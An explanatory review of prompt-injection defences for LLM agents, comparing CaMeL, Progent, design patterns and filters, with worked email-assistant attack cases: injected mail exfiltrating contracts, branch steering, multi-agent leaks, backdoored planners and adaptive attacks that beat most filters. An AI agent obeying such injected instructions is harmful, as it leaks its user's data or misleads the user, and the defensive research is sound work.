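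Progent has a language model write the rules, and that model can widen them during a task, so an attacker might try to persuade it that a malicious action is a routine step. Narisetty and colleagues tried this on part of AgentDojo with an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Ordinary injections succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent, and the attack on the rule-writing model succeeded 2.6% of the time. They suspect that disguising the malicious action also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They tried only one such attack, and their company builds defences of this kind. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

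Another rule lowers an agent's permissions when it reads untrusted text. It comes from a model of data integrity that K. J. Biba published in 1977. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data and can no longer change anything at a higher level. Under this rule, the email assistant would lose the power to send files as soon as it opened the inbox. That would stop the theft of the contracts, but it would also stop the assistant from answering suppliers. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem for these defences is how to handle tasks in which untrusted text has to lead to an action.

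The usual compromise is to ask the user to confirm the agent's actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is a small burden at a desktop computer and a larger one through a voice interface. A careful user would notice a reply addressed to a stranger, but might miss data hidden in invisible characters. Users also get tired of approving actions, and most testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code failed to refuse a dangerous command.

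Sandboxing means running code in an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. If a malformed attachment made the file reader run the sender's code, sandboxing would contain that code. It protects much less against misuse of a tool meant to reach the outside world, so the agent could still email the contracts out.

In the remaining approach, the software tracks where data came from by labelling each piece with its source and carrying the label forward to anything derived from it. This is hard with an ordinary agent, because the model reads everything together and any part of its output could depend on any part of its input. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of information flow in agents, notes that an ordinary tool-calling agent would always fail a check that its email contains only trusted data.

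### A plan that strangers can't change

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets around this by dividing the work between two models. Willison proposed this division in 2023. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts. A planning model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program to do the task. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

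If the owner asked the email assistant to answer this week's supplier queries, the planning model might write a program with these steps:

1. Fetch this week's messages from suppliers.
2. Have the quarantined model extract the question from each message.
3. Search the files for that question.
4. Have the quarantined model draft a reply from the message and the files.
5. Send the reply to the person who wrote the message.

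Suppose one message contains an instruction to forward every contract. The planning model never receives the message, and the program already exists by the time the quarantined model processes it, so the attacker can't add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which planned branch the program takes, but it can't create new branches. Parameterised queries protect a database in much the same way.

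A fixed plan isn't enough to protect the contracts, though, because an attacker could obtain them using only steps the planning model intended. The attacker's message could make the quarantined model extract "all current contracts" as the question in step 2 and copy the results into the draft in step 4. Step 5 would then send the draft to the attacker, who wrote the message.

CaMeL therefore also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and the tags carry over to anything derived from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. One policy might forbid sending text derived from a private file to anyone not allowed to read it. The attacker's draft would fail this check even if the contracts were hidden in invisible characters, because the interpreter checks the draft's sources, not its wording.

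The policy works only if somebody has correctly recorded who may read each contract. A supplier missing from the record gets no answer when it asks about its own contract, and the interpreter lets the theft through if the record gives access to too many people. An attacker who took over a real supplier's mailbox could still obtain whatever that supplier was allowed to see.

*The LLMbda Calculus* gives a more formal guarantee called noninterference, which means that changing untrusted data can't change any value that passes a test for being trusted. In its email example, the subject and body pass the test, so an injected instruction can't alter them. The guarantee doesn't cover the recipient's address, because the quarantined model extracts it from the untrusted email.

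### What CaMeL costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack using OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. *ToolFence* (2026), which tests several defences on AgentDojo, reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than lightweight filters and prompts.

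Narisetty and colleagues object that results like these come from a fixed set of attacks, which may be much weaker than those of an attacker who knows the defence. The objection matters less for CaMeL's fixed plan than for a trained model's resistance, because an attacker's wording can't add a step to a program that is already running. It matters more for the policies and tags, because a benchmark can't show whether a particular company has labelled its files correctly or thought of every harmful combination of steps.

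### Where the guarantee ends

Damianakis and Psounis list CaMeL's assumptions, which include a trustworthy user request and correct policies. They add that an attacker may still be able to combine data flows that the policies allow individually. Information can also leak through side channels. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such channels, one through indirect dependencies between values and one through errors that the attacker provokes.

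*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the same design to agents that operate a screen. The planning model has to write branches in advance for the different things the screen might show. An attacker who controls part of a web page can then make the agent take a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation, which the paper calls branch steering. Policies are also harder to write for these agents, because the effect of a click depends on what is clicked, and it might close a window or approve a payment.

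The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent used one agent to read a database and another to send notifications, and gave each agent its own copy of CaMeL. They asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans, but the summary carried the injected instruction, and the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

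Earlier we saw how an email assistant split into a reader and a sender could fail in this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, any system of this type that has more than one agent and reads untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity as a whole. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Protecting each agent separately therefore does leave a gap, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it. The experiments used no security policies, so they tested only the fixed plan. Agents also completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

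*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. CaMeL's own policies run only when the program is about to call a tool. Checking the whole plan could help against attacks in which every step is permitted but the order is wrong.

### Simpler designs for the same assistant

CaMeL follows one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The table shows how each pattern would apply to the email assistant.

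| Pattern | How it works | What a stranger's email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the assistant can't answer questions about the mail |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any mail | Change what the assistant writes, and sometimes whom it writes to |
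| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each message and may return only something simple, such as yes or no | Make the answer about that message wrong |
| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only by reference, without reading it | Change the text of a reply |
| Code, then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Change the text of a reply, unless a policy blocks it |
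| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Much the same as before, because this pattern guards against instructions in the request |

The designs that most limit strangers' influence also most limit what the assistant can do. Map-reduce is attractive for sorting mail, since a malicious message can affect little more than which folder it goes into. It wouldn't work for drafting replies, because a useful reply can't be reduced to yes or no.

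Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the planning designs to reduce an email assistant's usefulness only slightly, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what a stranger wrote. That seems right for a request like "answer this week's supplier queries", but it seems too optimistic for "deal with whatever came in today", where the owner wants the mail to determine the work.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user had specified and found that such vague requests are also the most dangerous. Injections succeeded much more often when the user told the agent to do whatever the content said than when the user named the action. The rules outside the model need a clear statement of what the user wants, which a vague request doesn't provide.

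### Whom the defences trust

The threat models in these papers leave out most attacks on the model itself. Ma and colleagues assume that the user is trustworthy and that nobody has tampered with the model. Narisetty and colleagues assume that the user's input is trusted and that the attacker doesn't control the model's weights. CaMeL's threat model excludes attacks whose only result is text.

Users who attack their own email assistant gain no new access to files, because the assistant has the same access as they do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude from this, in their analysis of such an assistant, that the user has nothing to gain from an attack. But a user could still gain a fraudulent letter that the model was trained to refuse to write.

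An attack outside a threat model may still meet some resistance, so it helps to consider what the rules would do in each case.

| Attack | Why the threat model excludes it | What rules outside the model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner uses a jailbreak to get a fraudulent letter | The user is trusted | Limit where the assistant can send it, but not what it says |
| A stranger's email makes the assistant give the owner a false summary | The assistant takes no forbidden action | Show that the summary came from a stranger's email |
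| The quarantined model has a backdoor | The model is untampered | Deny it tools and check the tags on what it writes |
| The planning model has a backdoor | The model is untampered | Block any planned tool call that breaks a policy |

In a jailbreak, the request comes from the owner, so CaMeL would treat it as trusted and turn it into a program. If the model wrote the letter, the interpreter would not block it. A rule about sending wouldn't help much either, because the owner could copy the letter from the screen. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) favours separating the parts of an agent, but many of the defences it surveys against malicious users are still safety classifiers and changes to the model.

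A false summary can do serious harm if the owner acts on it. An email might cause the assistant to report falsely that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the owner might then pay the wrong person, even though every tool worked as it should. Narisetty and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people act on more of what agents write.

The backdoor cases are more encouraging. A backdoored quarantined model can corrupt text, but so can one that obeys an injection, which CaMeL's design already assumes will happen. A backdoored planning model is worse, because the interpreter treats its program as trusted. But the planning model never reads email from strangers, so an attacker can't trigger the backdoor by sending one, and the policies apply to whatever it plans. These conclusions follow from the design, and experiments that assume an untampered model don't test them.

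Even the assumption of a trusted user can fail by accident. Narisetty and colleagues cite Willison's point that a user might paste in text from a hostile website, and the system would then label an attacker's words as the user's.

### Defences that rely on the model

Other defences try to make the model or a filter recognise attacks. They cover some attacks that the pipeline rules leave out, including jailbreaks, but have done badly against determined attackers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Some defences repeated the user's request or marked the untrusted text, some trained the model to resist attacks, some screened inputs or outputs, and some looked for signs of injection using information the attacker wasn't supposed to have.

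Most of these defences were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested them against attackers who adapted to each defence. The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning or automated search to improve attacks based on earlier results, and more than 500 people looked for attacks in a public contest. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

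Adaptive attacks were often far more successful than fixed ones. Two defences that altered the prompt let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter, did best of the detectors tested, but adaptive attacks still got past it 71% of the time. Against jailbreaks, the training method Circuit Breakers failed on every request in the test.

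These results show what a well-equipped attacker can do. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see a filter's confidence score. Someone sending one email to a stranger's assistant has neither advantage, so Nasr and colleagues still see filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they tested the defences on different tasks.

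Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker, which had a small number of attempts and saw only whether an injection had worked. PIGuard blocked all the fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. Five defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on that agent, and the adaptive attacker weakened all of them except Progent.

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL, so Progent's results are the best evidence here that rules outside the model hold up better against attackers who adapt. The evidence is encouraging, but neither test used an attacker as strong as the ones Nasr and colleagues used.

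### When the agent has to use what it reads

Progent looks less impressive on tasks that depend on outside content. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers, 41 of which proposed defences. They judged that, without a person's help, 34 of the 41 couldn't handle tasks in which the agent must decide what to do based on what it finds. Existing benchmarks contain few such tasks, so a defence can score well by ignoring outside content.

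They put CaMeL among the 34, which seems too harsh. Their examples of such tasks include copying a value from a document into a tool call and choosing between two actions based on a document's contents. CaMeL can do both if the planning model writes the steps in advance. It can't easily carry out "read this file and follow its instructions", because the planning model would have to read the file.

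Wang and colleagues then built a benchmark, AgentPI, and tested eight defences on it. Four changed the prompt and four, including Progent, watched or restricted the agent's actions. They didn't test CaMeL or any defence that retrains the model. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

The best defences almost eliminated attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool. They did little against attacks that changed the information the agent acted on without changing its choice of tool. For the email assistant, an attack of the first kind is an email that makes it forward the contracts, and one of the second kind is an email that makes it put the wrong account number in a payment request. A rule that permits payment requests will permit that one too, unless it also checks where the account number came from.

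With Progent, the agent completed fewer than 30% of the tasks even without an attack. It finished faster than the undefended agent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals. When Narisetty and colleagues let a model keep revising the rules, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Task Shield, which uses another model to check each action against the user's goal, took about three times as long as no defence. None of the eight defences combined strong protection with a useful and fast agent.

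### Seven layers and a theorem

Chu argues that developers need defences at every layer of an agent. Chu's survey sorts 116 papers into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, communication between agents, outside suppliers, and governance. It also sorts them into four classes by how long an attack takes to have its effect, from immediate attacks to dormant backdoors or slow drift.

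Chu reports that three of the seven cells with no published defence contain documented attacks, but the survey's account implies at least four. It lists no defence for dormant attacks on the model itself, yet places six papers in that cell, including one that demonstrates an attack.

These counts are uncertain because Chu classified all the papers without a second person to check the judgements, and Chu warns that the count for any cell could be off by one. Two of the three gaps Chu names rest on a single attack paper each, so one changed judgement could remove either gap. The survey also mostly leaves out vendor reports and talks at hacker conferences, where some working defences may appear first.

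Two broader patterns are more reliable. The slowest attacks on the outer three layers occupy 21% of the survey's grid but account for only 6.3% of its classifications. None of the ten security benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that last beyond one session. A company therefore has little evidence about whether a defence would catch a note planted in the email assistant's memory a month ago.

Chu also offers a theorem, according to which a control at one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes that the layers have no data in common, that the control reads data from only one layer, and that the attacker puts the malicious content only in another. If X is everything the control reads, this is supposed to give

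P(X | attack) = P(X | no attack),

from which it follows that

P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm | no attack).

The second line follows from the first because an alarm that depends only on X can't respond to something that leaves X unchanged. The theorem is therefore little more than a restatement of its definitions, and it provides no evidence about how real defences perform.

There is also a gap before the first line, because an attacker can put malicious content in only one layer and still cause changes in others. The stranger's email enters the assistant through a tool, but the orchestration code then turns it into tokens for the model, which a text filter can examine. A poisoned note starts in memory, but to steal the contracts it has to cause a tool call, and a rule about recipients can block that call. Chu says that dangerous attacks often cross several layers, and the theorem doesn't apply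 to those.

A control can't detect an attack that has no effect on what the control examines. Checking the signature on a model's weights won't reveal instructions injected into an email. A rule about tool calls won't detect a jailbreak that produces only a forbidden answer, because the model never calls a tool.
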